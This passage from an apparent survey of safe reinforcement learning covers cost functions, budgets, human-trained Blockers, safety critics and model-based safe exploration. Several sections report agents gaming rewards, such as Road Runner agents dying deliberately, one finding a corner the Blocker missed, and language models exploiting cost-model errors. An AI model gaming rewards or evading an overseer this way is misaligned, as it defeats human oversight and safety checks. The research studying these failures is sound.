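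The designer must next choose between an on-off cost and a graded one. Safety Gym uses an on-off cost by default, which is 1 at any step where the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* recommends restricting costs to this form because it makes them easier to specify. The budget is also easier to interpret, since it limits the number of unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues allowed a total cost of 25 in an episode of 1,000 steps, so the robot may do something unsafe in up to 2.5% of its steps.

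However, an on-off cost does not reflect severity. A step at the edge of a hazard receives the same cost as a step at its centre, and a robot one centimetre outside gets no warning. *AutoCost* (2023) reports that leading methods given on-off costs still fail to reach zero violations in Safety Gym, and uses an evolutionary search to find an additional cost that helps. A graded cost could provide the warning, but its designer has to choose where it starts and how steeply it rises.

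Even an on-off cost needs a line between safe and unsafe, and it is often hard to see why the line is where it is. Ji and colleagues include a task in which two robotic hands throw and catch a ball. One joint of the forefinger can move between −20° and 20°, and the cost is

$$c_t=\mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{angle}_4\notin[-10^\circ,\,10^\circ]\bigr].$$

A stricter version also limits two other joints to between 22.5° and 67.5°, though they can bend from 0° to 90°. It assigns a cost of 1 if any of the three joints is out of range, no matter how far. Each permitted range is exactly half of the joint's full range. The speed limits in Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* tasks are similar. According to the documentation, a robot incurs a cost of 1 at each step where it exceeds half the top speed of a robot trained without any constraint. Half is a sensible setting for a benchmark, where the constraint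 has to interfere with the task, but it doesn't indicate the speed at which a robot becomes dangerous.

One of those robots, the Swimmer, also needed an exception. It moves forward by swinging from side to side, so a limit on its total speed would penalise the swinging. The developers had to know this to write the rule correctly, and they limit only its forward speed.

Unlike the documentation, the paper by Ji and colleagues describes the speed cost as the robot's speed itself. Taken literally, that would penalize all movement, and a robot would get the lowest cost by standing still. The documentation is more likely to be right, since the tasks are supposed to have a speed limit, but a reader who implemented the paper's description would train a robot that behaves very differently.

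### Adding up hazards

Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind of hazard and a combined cost. The combined cost can be the sum, or it can be 1 whenever any of the separate costs is above zero. Suppose a robot touches a vase and a pillar while it is inside a hazard area. That step has a cost of 3 under the sum and 1 under the other rule. A budget of 25 therefore allows eight such steps under the sum and 25 under the other rule.

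In their experiments, Ray and colleagues used the second rule with a single budget for all hazards. This makes the hazards interchangeable, so a robot that stays out of the circles can use the whole budget hitting gremlins. In a home, a cleaning robot that rarely bumped the skirting boards could hit a toddler and still stay within its budget. Separate budgets would prevent that, but somebody has to choose each one, and Ubisoft notes that ordinary Lagrangian training can become unstable and inefficient with several constraints.

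Safety Gym does not fix a budget, because Ray and colleagues regard that as the system designer's job. Their budget of 25 has still become something of a convention. Ji and colleagues, Tomilin and colleagues, and Moghimi and Ávila Pires all use it, on tasks with quite different hazards.

### Costs that depend on the situation

A safe distance between cars is harder to define than a circle on the floor because it depends on the conditions. Liu and colleagues give the example of a car merging onto a highway. A small gap is acceptable when the weather is good and traffic is dense and slow, but the gap has to be larger when the weather is bad and traffic is sparse and fast.

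Some of this follows from physics. A car travelling at speed $v$ needs a distance of about

$$v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

to stop, where $t_r$ is the driver's reaction time, $\mu$ is the friction between tyres and road, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With a reaction time of one second, a car at 30 kilometres per hour on a dry road ($\mu=0.7$) stops in about 13 metres. At 110 kilometres per hour on a wet road ($\mu=0.4$), it needs about 150. A cost function that demanded a fixed gap of 50 metres would forbid practically every merge in a traffic jam and allow a dangerous one in the rain.

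A designer could include the stopping distance in the cost function, but the car would then need to estimate friction. The formula also has no term for traffic density, which matters because a driver in a jam who waits for a large gap may never merge. Liu and colleagues describe such constraints as dependent on context, changing over time and partly rooted in the expert's own experience. For example, an experienced driver can judge a gap at a glance without being able to write down the rule.

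Ji and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their benchmark. It does not fully include constraints about people, which they say matter greatly when humans and AI systems work together. A few lines of code can detect most of the hazards in these benchmarks.

Designers of reward functions have the same problem. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) argues that designers write rewards with particular training situations in mind, so an agent should treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in those situations and be cautious in others. If the training environments contain no lava, the designer will not think to penalise it. The same caution makes sense for a cost function whose author did not anticipate an object, such as a vase.

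Training agents on the score of the video game Road Runner produced the wrong behaviour. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports that the agents learn to get themselves killed at a precise moment so that they can repeat part of Level 1, where they earn more points than they could on Level 2. A constraint against dying would rule this out, but someone has to notice or anticipate the trick. Ray and colleagues report the general criticism that hand-written specifications can fail to penalise some unsafe behaviour or accidentally encourage harm.

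### Why a very large penalty doesn't solve the problem

Replacing the budget with a penalty so large that no agent would choose a violation can create other problems. It would at least prevent cases like the one in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), where a self-driving car can profit from violations when its fares exceed its collision fines.

Yang and colleagues warned about an agent that refuses to move, and Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* shows how hard it can be to do better than such an agent. The experiment varied the penalty for side effects in SafeLife, a game in which agents create or remove patterns. When the task was to create patterns, every agent had a negative overall score, so an agent that did nothing would have beaten them all. In the easier task of removing patterns, the size of the penalty hardly mattered until it reached about 0.35, where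 the trade-off between safety and performance became abrupt.

Replacing the penalty with a budget does not always help. Ji and colleagues tested eight constrained methods on a four-legged robot that had to walk to a goal among hazards. Three had almost no cost but earned only 5%, 0% and 0% of an unconstrained robot's reward. A fourth earned no reward and still used 90% of its cost budget. Ray and colleagues had also found that constrained agents struggled to learn to walk safely with this robot, although unconstrained agents learned to walk and constrained agents learned to steer simpler robots.

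Saunders and colleagues tested an extreme penalty on the game Pong. They defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle coming close to the bottom of the screen, and made the penalty larger than the total reward an agent could earn in an episode. The agents learned to avoid most catastrophes but never stopped causing them altogether.

The researchers traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned as it trains on new data. An agent that has learned to avoid the bottom of the screen soon has little recent experience of it, so further training can overwrite the lesson, and the agent has to break the rule occasionally to relearn it. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. While training continued, it attempted 0.012 catastrophes per episode. The rate fell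 to 0.003 when the researchers stopped training, and to zero when they also made the agent always choose its most probable action.

Some algorithms cannot use a very large penalty. The one that Saunders and colleagues used for the game Space Invaders turns every reward into +1 or −1, so the penalty for a catastrophe cannot exceed one point.

### A person who blocks the agent

The main method of Saunders and colleagues requires no formula for the constraint. Instead, a human overseer identifies catastrophic actions, defined as those the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances. At each step, the overseer sees the current screen and the agent's proposed action. If the action is catastrophic, the overseer blocks it and sends a safe action to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty. The software stores each state and proposed action, labelled by whether the overseer blocked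 it.

After about four and a half hours, the researchers train a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions. The Blocker then takes over for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed. It stays active throughout, so it can still stop an agent that forgets the rule from breaking it. The Blocker scores each proposed action and intervenes when the score exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold low enough to catch practically every catastrophe, accepting some false alarms.

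| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The agents with a Blocker also learned to play well. In Pong, the same Blocker worked for agents with different designs and learning algorithms, and even for one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden area. This partly addresses the complaint about reuse, although all of these agents played the same game.

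Road Runner was harder because there are more ways to die and dying could raise the agent's score. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual trick, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker did not detect the danger. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers went through the 20,000 labelled frames, spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. It is worrying that a few wrong labels could matter so much, because an agent that gets more reward by getting past the Blocker will, in effect, search for its errors.

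Parts of the method still depended on human choices. The Blocker learned when to intervene but not which safe action to substitute, so a person specified the replacement or the software made the agent choose again. Saunders and colleagues also picked catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. A heavy cleaning robot at full speed may become unable to avoid the television well before reaching it, so its overseer would have to anticipate the collision.

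### How much labour the labels take

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's total time as

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophe among them, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120. The overseer therefore looked at about 20,000 observations in a little under four and a half hours, to teach the Blocker to keep a paddle away from the edge of a screen.

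The method was practical because a new agent makes mistakes constantly. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Starting with an agent this careful would have meant 110 days of labelling to collect the same 120 examples, because it so rarely makes the mistakes that need labelling. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with dangerous ledges, the researchers estimate that a person would have to watch for at least a year.

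"Trial without Error" suggests letting the overseer rest while the agent is in familiar situations. This requires an algorithm that never fails to call the overseer when a new danger appears, which may be no easier to build than the Blocker. The paper also suggests using agents that deliberately look for catastrophes early on, and asking overseers to explain what was wrong, which takes longer per label but might reduce the number of labels needed.

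### Interventions since then

Later researchers have made more use of the overseer's interventions. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a method by Hilleli and El-Yaniv in which a classifier learns from people to detect unsafe states. When it detects one, a safe policy trained on human demonstrations takes control, so nobody has to specify replacement actions one by one.

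*UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews several more recent methods for robots. ThriftyDAgger uses novelty and risk to decide when to intervene, much as Saunders and colleagues had proposed. RLIF gives the robot a negative reward when a person takes over. The person's corrections don't have to be nearly optimal, so someone who can see that a robot is about to do damage can help train it without being an expert at the task.

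But an intervention can be an ambiguous label. *UniIntervene++* notes that people step in both when a robot's exploration is unsafe and when it is merely unproductive. If the owner of a cleaning robot takes the controls because it keeps circling the same chair, a method that penalizes every takeover treats this the same as a near miss with the television. That may be acceptable for learning the task, but it makes interventions a poor basis for a cost function.

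*UniIntervene++* also finds that these systems generally leave the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. Nine years after the Pong experiments, researchers are still trying to remove the need for a human supervisor. The paper's own method trains a second agent to do those jobs while the robot learns, with human takeover as a backstop.

### Learning a cost from recorded behaviour

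People can also judge behaviour afterwards, from recordings. This removes the time pressure, and one judgement can cover a whole trajectory, but the person can no longer prevent harm. Liu and colleagues list a 2024 method by Papadimitriou and Brown that estimates constraints from preferences.

A common way to learn from comparisons is to give a person two recordings, $A$ and $B$, and ask which was less safe. A neural network assigns a cost to each step, and $C(A)$ and $C(B)$ are the totals. Training adjusts the network so that the formula

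$$P(A\text{ is less safe than }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C(A)-C(B))}}$$

matches the person's answers. If the totals are 3 and 1, the model predicts that a person will call $A$ less safe about 88% of the time.

The learner has to work out which steps were responsible, and a single answer about two recordings of 1,000 steps helps little with that. Comparisons also cannot determine a budget. If both totals rise by 10, the prediction is still 88%, so the answers show which recording was worse but not whether either was acceptable. Someone has to label individual recordings as safe or unsafe to provide that information.

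Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains language models using both comparisons and individual labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the ones they prefer. For Safe RLHF, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt once for helpfulness and once for harm, and also label each answer as harmful or harmless. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model. The harm comparisons train a cost model, and the individual labels push the cost of harmful answers above zero and the cost of harmless ones below it. Training then increases the language model's reward while a Lagrange multiplier holds down its average cost. Ji and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Safe RLHF, cite it as evidence that safe reinforcement learning can make language models less toxic.

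Because this cost can be negative, a very harmless answer can offset a harmful one in the average. The cost model can also make mistakes, and a language model may learn to produce answers that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless, much as the Road Runner agent found its corner. Annotators may then have to label these new answers too.

None of these people had to express harm or danger as a formula, so labels do address the complaint about mathematics. But people have to judge thousands of examples, and someone has to decide what they should count as a violation. The owner of the cleaning robot would have to spend at least an afternoon watching it clean.

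## Can an agent learn where danger lies with few or no violations?

A heavy robot needs room to brake, so a label that marks only the crash comes too late. A safety critic is a neural network that gives earlier warning by estimating how likely a failure is if the agent takes a given action and then follows a given policy. To train it, a person only has to supply a test for whether a failure has happened. It is easy to see that a robot has fallen over, but few people could write down which joint angles and speeds lead to a fall.

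### From a failure label to an early warning

Let $I(s)$ be 1 if the failure has happened in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define the critic of a policy $\pi$ by the recursion

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=I(s)+\bigl(1-I(s)\bigr)\,\gamma\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\bigr],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that $\pi$ takes there. A failure ends the episode, so nothing is added after it.

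For example, suppose a robot's policy always drives it forward along a corridor that ends at a staircase, and the discount $\gamma$ is 0.9. The value is 1 once the robot has fallen. Driving forward has a value of $0.9\times 1=0.9$ in the last cell before the stairs and $0.9\times 0.9=0.81$ one cell further back. The trained critic therefore signals danger along the whole corridor, even though only the fall is labeled.

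Now suppose the policy always turns back in the last cell and never returns. From the cell before it, driving forward has a value of 0, because the robot's next action takes it away from the stairs. If the policy turns back only half the time, the value is $0.9\times 0.5\times 0.9=0.405$. The corridor, the label and the action are the same in all three cases, but the values are 0.81, 0.405 and 0. A safety critic is therefore specific to one policy and one environment, like the cost critic that Stooke and colleagues trained.

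Because of the discount, the value isn't quite a probability either. Under the policy that always drives forward, the fall is certain from every cell, yet ten steps before it the value is only 0.35. The discount also determines how far ahead the critic gives a useful warning. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) plotted critics for several simple mazes and found that a higher discount produces warnings further from the walls. If the discount is too high, the warnings spread until safe and unsafe places are hard to tell apart.

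### One critic for several tasks

Srinivasan and colleagues designed SQRL so that an agent could learn a critic once and then use it on other tasks. The agent first practises where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator or on a task in which the robot moves slowly. It then learns a more dangerous task while the critic restricts its actions.

The restriction is a filter. Given a threshold $\epsilon$, the agent follows

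$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}\pi(a\mid s) & \text{if } Q(s,a)\le\epsilon,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The software samples several actions, discards those whose estimated risk is above the threshold and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the action with the lowest estimated risk, which usually steadies the robot but earns little reward. Training also uses a Lagrange multiplier to push the policy toward proposing actions that will pass.

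The filter also operates during practice, because the critic must estimate the risk of the policy that will use it. If the critic learned from all of the agent's past experience, it would rate even careful actions as dangerous, because the reckless policies from early in training often crashed after taking them. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on recent episodes of the filtered policy. They also choose practice actions that fall just below the threshold, to collect data where the distinction between safe and unsafe matters most. In one departure from the theory, the software samples the next action from the unfiltered policy when it computes the critic's training targets, because an untrained critic would reject nearly every action.

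The SQRL experiments used three simulated problems. In the first, a four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning the faster gait, and an agent with the same practice but no critic fell about three times as often. A variant kept the speed the same and raised the friction under the robot's feet by 25%. In the second problem, a five-fingered hand practised turning a cube by 90 degrees and then had to turn it by 135. The hand dropped the cube less often with SQRL than with any other method, but the agent without a critic became better at the task. In the third, a "drunk spider" that moves with random errors could reach its goal by a narrow bridge between two pits of lava or by a long detour. The spider fell in 1% of cases while learning. It took the detour with a threshold of 0.05 and the bridge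 with a threshold of 0.2.

The default threshold was 0.1 and the default discount factor was 0.7. A fall that is certain to happen in seven steps therefore has a value of $0.7^7\approx 0.08$ and passes the filter. This horizon is short compared with the four-legged robot's 500-step episodes. It is enough for a robot that can steady itself within six steps, but a vehicle with a long braking distance would need a higher discount factor.

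Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy in the second phase keeps the discounted risk of failure below the threshold. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that practice covered every state and action the new task will lead to, that every safe state has an action that may lead to another safe state, and that any action able to cause a failure causes it with a probability above the threshold. They note that their experiments do not rely on these assumptions. The assumption about coverage is the hardest to accept, because a robot that learns to run faster has to move in ways it did not practise. The assumption about safe actions fails for the heavy cleaning robot in its last half metre before the television, where it has broken nothing yet but can no longer stop. (Control engineers call the set of such states the backward reachable tube.)

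SQRL is directly relevant to the complaint by Yang and colleagues that agents must be retrained from scratch for each new task, though it appeared a year earlier and is not among the five exploration papers they cite. It keeps its knowledge of danger in a separate critic network, which the agent can reuse when the reward changes. But the critic depends on the dynamics and one policy's behavior as well as the failure label, so it transfers less freely than a cost function would. In all the experiments, the robot and the kind of failure stayed the same, and the new task resembled the old one. A person had to supply the failure test, a practice environment where the agent could fail, the threshold and the discount. The threshold and discount had to be tuned during practice because tuning them on the real task would be unsafe.

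### A second policy for getting out of trouble

A filter can only reject actions the policy proposes, so the agent needs another source of actions when every proposal is dangerous. *Recovery RL* therefore trains two policies. The task policy learns from the reward alone, and the recovery policy learns to lower the critic's estimate of risk. At each step the task policy proposes an action, and the recovery policy acts instead if the estimated risk is above the threshold.

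The switch complicates training because the task policy receives the outcome of an action it did not choose. If it were trained on the recovery action, it would never learn that its own proposal makes no progress, and it might keep proposing the same thing. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the outcome under the action that the task policy proposed. In the training data, driving at a wall then moves the robot away from the wall. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

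Before the agent explores, Recovery RL trains the critic and the recovery policy on recorded examples of violations. In the navigation tasks, the researchers put the robot in random places and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In a task where a gripper has to lift a red block without toppling its neighbours, they guided the gripper towards the block and added random errors to its movements near the end. The table shows how many recorded steps they used and how many were violations. The last column gives the share of later violations that happened while the recovery policy was already in control, both for a version that acts directly and for one that plans with a learned model of the dynamics.

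| Task | Recorded steps | Violations among them | Later violations during recovery (direct, planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83%, 86% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72%, 58% |
| Lifting a block | 20,000 | 363 | 95%, 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 55%, 27% |
| Surgical robot with a camera | 6,000 | 649 | 0%, not run |

A high figure means that the critic detected the danger but the recovery policy could not escape it, perhaps because the warning came too late. Thananjeyan and colleagues think such a critic could still be useful, since the robot could call a human supervisor. The 0% for the surgical robot is more worrying because the critic gave no warning before any of the times that robot touched an obstacle, so the robot would not have called a supervisor.

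The researchers scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations, after adding one to both. By this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in six simulated tasks and 3 times better on the surgical robot. The ratio lets enough successes make up for violations, so a robot with 500 successes and 9 violations scores about the same as one with 100 successes and 1 violation. The score also leaves out the violations in the recorded data, which included hundreds of steps in which a real surgical robot was in collision. The comparison is still fair between most of the methods, because every method with a critic received the same recordings.

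In the block task, Recovery RL worked well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000, but it did much worse with no training in advance. Stopping the updates to the critic and recovery policy during exploration had a far smaller effect, so the agent learned about danger mostly from failures that someone had arranged.

Thananjeyan and colleagues used yes-or-no labels, but someone still had to define them. A block counted as toppled when it tilted by at least 15 degrees. For the surgical robot, they trained another network to detect collisions from joint positions and other readings. In a further experiment with that robot, the forbidden area was an invisible zone in the middle of the workspace, which the robot could learn about only from the labels.

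### Overestimating the danger on purpose

A critic that underestimates risk lets the agent walk into failure, while one that overestimates it costs some reward. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore train a critic to err on the side of danger. Their training loss is

$$\alpha\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\Bigr)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Q(s,a)-\text{target})^2\bigr].$$

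The squared term fits the critic to the recursion, as before. Lowering the first term raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy favours and reduces it for actions in the data. If the policy keeps acting as it has before, the two averages cancel. When it starts to favour an action it has rarely tried, the estimated risk of that action rises until further experience corrects it. The weight $\alpha$ controls the size of this effect.

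The method also adjusts the threshold before each batch of episodes, setting it to $(1-\gamma)(\chi-\hat V)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount, $\chi$ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and $\hat V$ is the failure rate in the previous batch. With a permitted failure rate of 3%, a recent rate of 2% and a discount of 0.99, an action passes only if its estimated risk is below 0.0001. If the recent rate is above the permitted rate, the threshold becomes negative and practically no action passes, so the agent takes the least risky of up to a hundred sampled actions.

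Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a bound on the failure probability after each update. It has the same form as the CPO bound, but adds a term for sampling error and subtracts $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\Delta$ is the amount by which the critic deliberately overstates the average cost advantage. At CPO's own settings, $\Delta$ would have to be about 28 times $\epsilon_c$, the largest average cost advantage in any state, to cancel the error that CPO allows. In practice, this bound therefore guarantees little more than CPO's. They also show that if the limit tightens over time in the right way, total failures grow in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, so four times as much training would cause about twice as many failures.

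In the experiments, simulated agents steered through mazes with traps, pushed a block across a table or walked on four legs. The conservative critic reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task reward. In the walking task, every method started with a controller that could already keep the robot standing.

This method uses neither recorded violations nor a separate place to practise. A person supplies only the failure signal and the limit $\chi$, so the agent has to discover for itself what leads to failure. Even with the limit set to zero, there were "quite a few failures" early in training. The failure rate dropped below the chosen limit only after about 500 episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues say that an agent with only a failure signal cannot avoid failing a few times. SQRL and Recovery RL move those failures to a simulator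 or a supervised session, where they do less harm, but an agent needs some prior knowledge to avoid them altogether.

### Starting from something known to be safe

An agent can use a little advance knowledge to gain more. Suppose the cleaning robot must always be able to stop within 30 centimetres. Its braking distance at higher speeds is unknown, but the robot can measure it each time it stops. The owner knows that it stops in 5 centimetres from 0.2 metres per second, and that each extra 0.1 metres per second adds at most 15 centimetres.

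The robot may need up to 20 centimetres to stop at 0.3 metres per second, which is acceptable, and up to 35 at 0.4, which is not. It tries 0.3 and stops in 11 centimetres. This lowers the upper estimate for 0.4 to 26, so the robot tries that speed and stops in 20. The upper estimate for 0.5 is then 35, so it stays below that speed. It has doubled its speed without failing to stop in time. But these estimates assume that each extra 0.1 metres per second adds at most 15 centimetres. If a wet patch on the floor makes it add 40, the first experiment could end in a collision.

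Real measurements are noisy, so researchers usually replace the single measurement with a confidence interval. They often compute it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a standard deviation for every possible input. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows further away. The agent tries an input only if the pessimistic end of its interval is safe. The model must be calibrated, meaning that the true value falls within its intervals with a stated probability. A person supplies a safety signal the agent can measure, a threshold, a safe starting point and an assumption about how quickly the signal can change.

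*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) describes safe Bayesian optimisation, which applies this idea directly to a controller's settings. These methods have worked on real machines with few failures, but only for controllers with a handful of parameters. ActSafe applies the same principle to policies of any size by learning the dynamics instead.

### ActSafe

In ActSafe, the unknown is how the state changes when the agent acts. The cost function is known in advance, so if the agent could predict where a policy would take it, it could compute the cost before trying the policy. After each episode it fits a model of the dynamics with calibrated uncertainty. Many versions of the dynamics are consistent with the data, and ActSafe accepts a policy only if its expected total cost is within budget under the worst of them:

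$$\max_{f\in\mathcal{Q}_n} J_c(\pi,f)\le d.$$

Here $\mathcal{Q}_n$ is the set of plausible dynamics after $n$ episodes, $J_c(\pi,f)$ is the expected cost of policy $\pi$ if the true dynamics are $f$, and $d$ is the budget.

In its first stage, the method ignores the reward and chooses, among the acceptable policies, one that should pass through the states where the model is least certain. The new data reduce the uncertainty, so more policies become acceptable. Once this set is large enough, the agent starts pursuing reward. If it pursued reward from the start, it would have no reason to collect data near the edge of what it knows to be safe, so it might never learn enough to accept the best policy.

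As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost of every episode stays within budget and the agent ends with a nearly optimal policy among those it could reach safely. The proof requires an initial set of policies known to be safe, random noise of a known kind, and dynamics and costs that change smoothly. The near-optimality guarantee can require an enormous number of episodes. The bound on that number grows with the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64. Because the safety guarantee covers only expected cost, the agent may still occasionally break something.

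On two small control problems, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe used Gaussian processes and followed its theory closely. It explored for ten episodes without incurring any cost. A version that relied on the model's average prediction violated the safety constraint, as did an exploration method that ignores safety, though both earned somewhat more reward than ActSafe.

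The larger experiments used camera images in Safety Gym. Gaussian processes can't handle that much data, so the researchers trained several neural network models and measured uncertainty by how much their predictions disagreed. This gives a weaker guarantee, because networks that make the same mistake show no disagreement. Instead of a safe starting policy, the agent had a warm-up period of 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the total data, in which violations did not count. At Safety Gym's usual 1,000 steps per episode, that is 200 episodes.

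After the warm-up, ActSafe broke the constraint much less often than CPO and two recent methods for camera images, although one of those earned slightly more reward. In three harder tasks, where the robot was rewarded only for reaching its goal, ActSafe did much better than an agent that simply pursued the reward, and in one of them it broke the constraint once. As and colleagues argue that a supervised warm-up is a realistic way to provide the prior knowledge that safety requires. That seems right, but it means that the camera experiments, like SQRL, move the early failures to a period when they are tolerated.

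### A cautious policy as a fallback

ActSafe checks a whole policy before an episode begins, whereas SOOPER, a method by Wendl and colleagues, checks each action during the episode. SOOPER starts with a safe but mediocre prior policy, which an engineer might obtain from a simulator or recorded data. The agent may follow its new policy as long as switching to the prior would still keep the total cost within budget.

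Let $c_{<t}$ be the discounted cost so far in the episode, and let $Q_c(s_t,a_t)$ be a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action $a_t$ now and following the prior from then on. The agent takes the action only if

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^{t}\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

Suppose there is no discount and the budget is 25. If the robot has incurred 14 and would incur at most 8 more after switching to the prior, the total would be at most 22, so it can continue with its own policy. If it has incurred 18, the total could reach 26, so the prior takes over. The robot can visit places that the prior would avoid, as long as switching to the prior would still keep the total within the budget.

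SOOPER makes the estimate pessimistic by adding a penalty wherever the learned dynamics are uncertain. This avoids a search for the worst plausible model, but the proof requires a large penalty. With a discount of 0.99 and a nine-dimensional state, it multiplies the uncertainty by about 400, before further factors for the size of the costs, the noise and the required confidence. If an engineer used the penalty from the proof, the prior policy would often take over even when the uncertainty was small.

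SOOPER's training needs no Lagrange multiplier. The new policy trains in episodes simulated with the learned model, each of which ends when the prior would take over in reality. The agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior would earn from there. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm therefore learns to avoid triggering the prior whenever it can safely do better, and its behaviour in simulation need not be safe.

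Wendl and colleagues prove that, with SOOPER, every real episode satisfies the constraint with high probability. They also bound the reward lost over all of training, whereas ActSafe may perform poorly while it explores without regard to reward. They report that SOOPER was safer and earned more reward than other leading methods on Safety Gym and a second benchmark, and that it worked on a real robot.

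The proof relies on assumptions about noise and smoothness similar to ActSafe's, and on a stronger one about the prior. From every state, the prior's expected future cost must be no higher than that of the best permitted policy. This includes states the prior would never reach by itself, which are where the agent is likely to need it. If an engineer trained the prior in a simulator, the difference between the simulator and reality must also stay within a known limit. If the engineer underestimates that difference, the fallback itself could cause a collision.

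These assumptions are still milder than those of some other methods. The 2023 method MASE relies on an emergency stop that can in effect halt time in any state, according to Wendl and colleagues, but a heavy robot at full speed has no such action.

ActSafe and SOOPER take the cost function as given. They prevent most of the violations that exploration would otherwise cause, but a person still has to write the constraint and, with these methods, also find a safe policy.

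### Exploring once and planning for any reward

In reward-free exploration, an agent explores without any reward and builds a model of the dynamics. The goal is a model accurate enough that, when the agent later receives a reward, it can compute a policy without returning to the real world. In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) also require every exploration episode to satisfy a constraint.

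Their framework, SWEET, starts with a known cost function, a budget $\tau$ and a baseline policy whose expected cost is comfortably below the budget. It scales costs so that an episode's total is never more than 1. It also computes a quantity $U(\pi)$, which bounds how wrong the model can be about the expected total reward or cost of policy $\pi$. Exploration proceeds as follows:

1. The agent runs the current policy, with a small chance of a random action at a few of the steps, and updates the model.
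2. If the model is still too uncertain about the baseline, the agent keeps to the baseline.
3. Otherwise, it considers every policy whose estimated cost plus $U(\pi)$ is within the budget, less an allowance for the random actions, and chooses the one with the largest $U(\pi)$.
4. When even that policy has a small enough $U(\pi)$, exploration ends.

Suppose the budget is 0.1, the baseline has a cost of 0.04, and the random actions can add at most 0.02. A new policy is acceptable if its estimated cost plus its uncertainty is at most 0.08. The random actions can then raise its true cost to at most 0.1.

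After exploration, a person can specify any reward and even a new constraint. The agent then uses its model to find the highest-reward policy whose estimated cost, plus a margin for uncertainty, is within the new budget. Huang and colleagues prove that this policy is nearly optimal and satisfies the constraint with high probability. In the two settings they analyse, their method needs about as many episodes as the best methods that explore without any constraint.

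An agent can, surprisingly, plan under a looser constraint than the one it explored under, even though its best policy may then be one it was never allowed to follow. It can do this by trying forbidden behaviour rarely during exploration. If a policy always knocks over the television, at a cost of 1, a mixture that follows it in one episode out of fifty and the baseline in the rest has an expected cost of about 0.06, which is within budget. Huang and colleagues require $U$ to be concave, so the mixture's uncertainty is at least one fiftieth of the dangerous policy's. Exploration that makes the mixture's uncertainty small enough therefore also limits the dangerous policy's. The theorem guarantees "zero constraint violation" during exploration only in the sense that the expected cost stays within budget, so the agent may still knock over the television in some episodes.

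ActSafe's pendulum experiment is a practical example of the same idea. The agent first explored without a reward, then used its model to plan the swing.

This answers part of the complaint about reuse. If the owner of the cleaning robot wants it to water the plants, a robot that has explored in this way can compute the new policy from its model without more trial and error near the television, because the dynamics are the same for every task. If the owner moves the furniture or replaces the robot, the model is wrong and exploration has to start again, with a baseline that is safe in the new conditions. The guarantees also cover only problems with a finite number of actions and either few enough states to list in a table or dynamics with a simple mathematical structure, so they don't cover a robot that sees a living room through a camera. The owner still has to supply a cost function for the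 television, and another if the robot must not overwater the plants.

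## What does an agent learn by copying safe experts?

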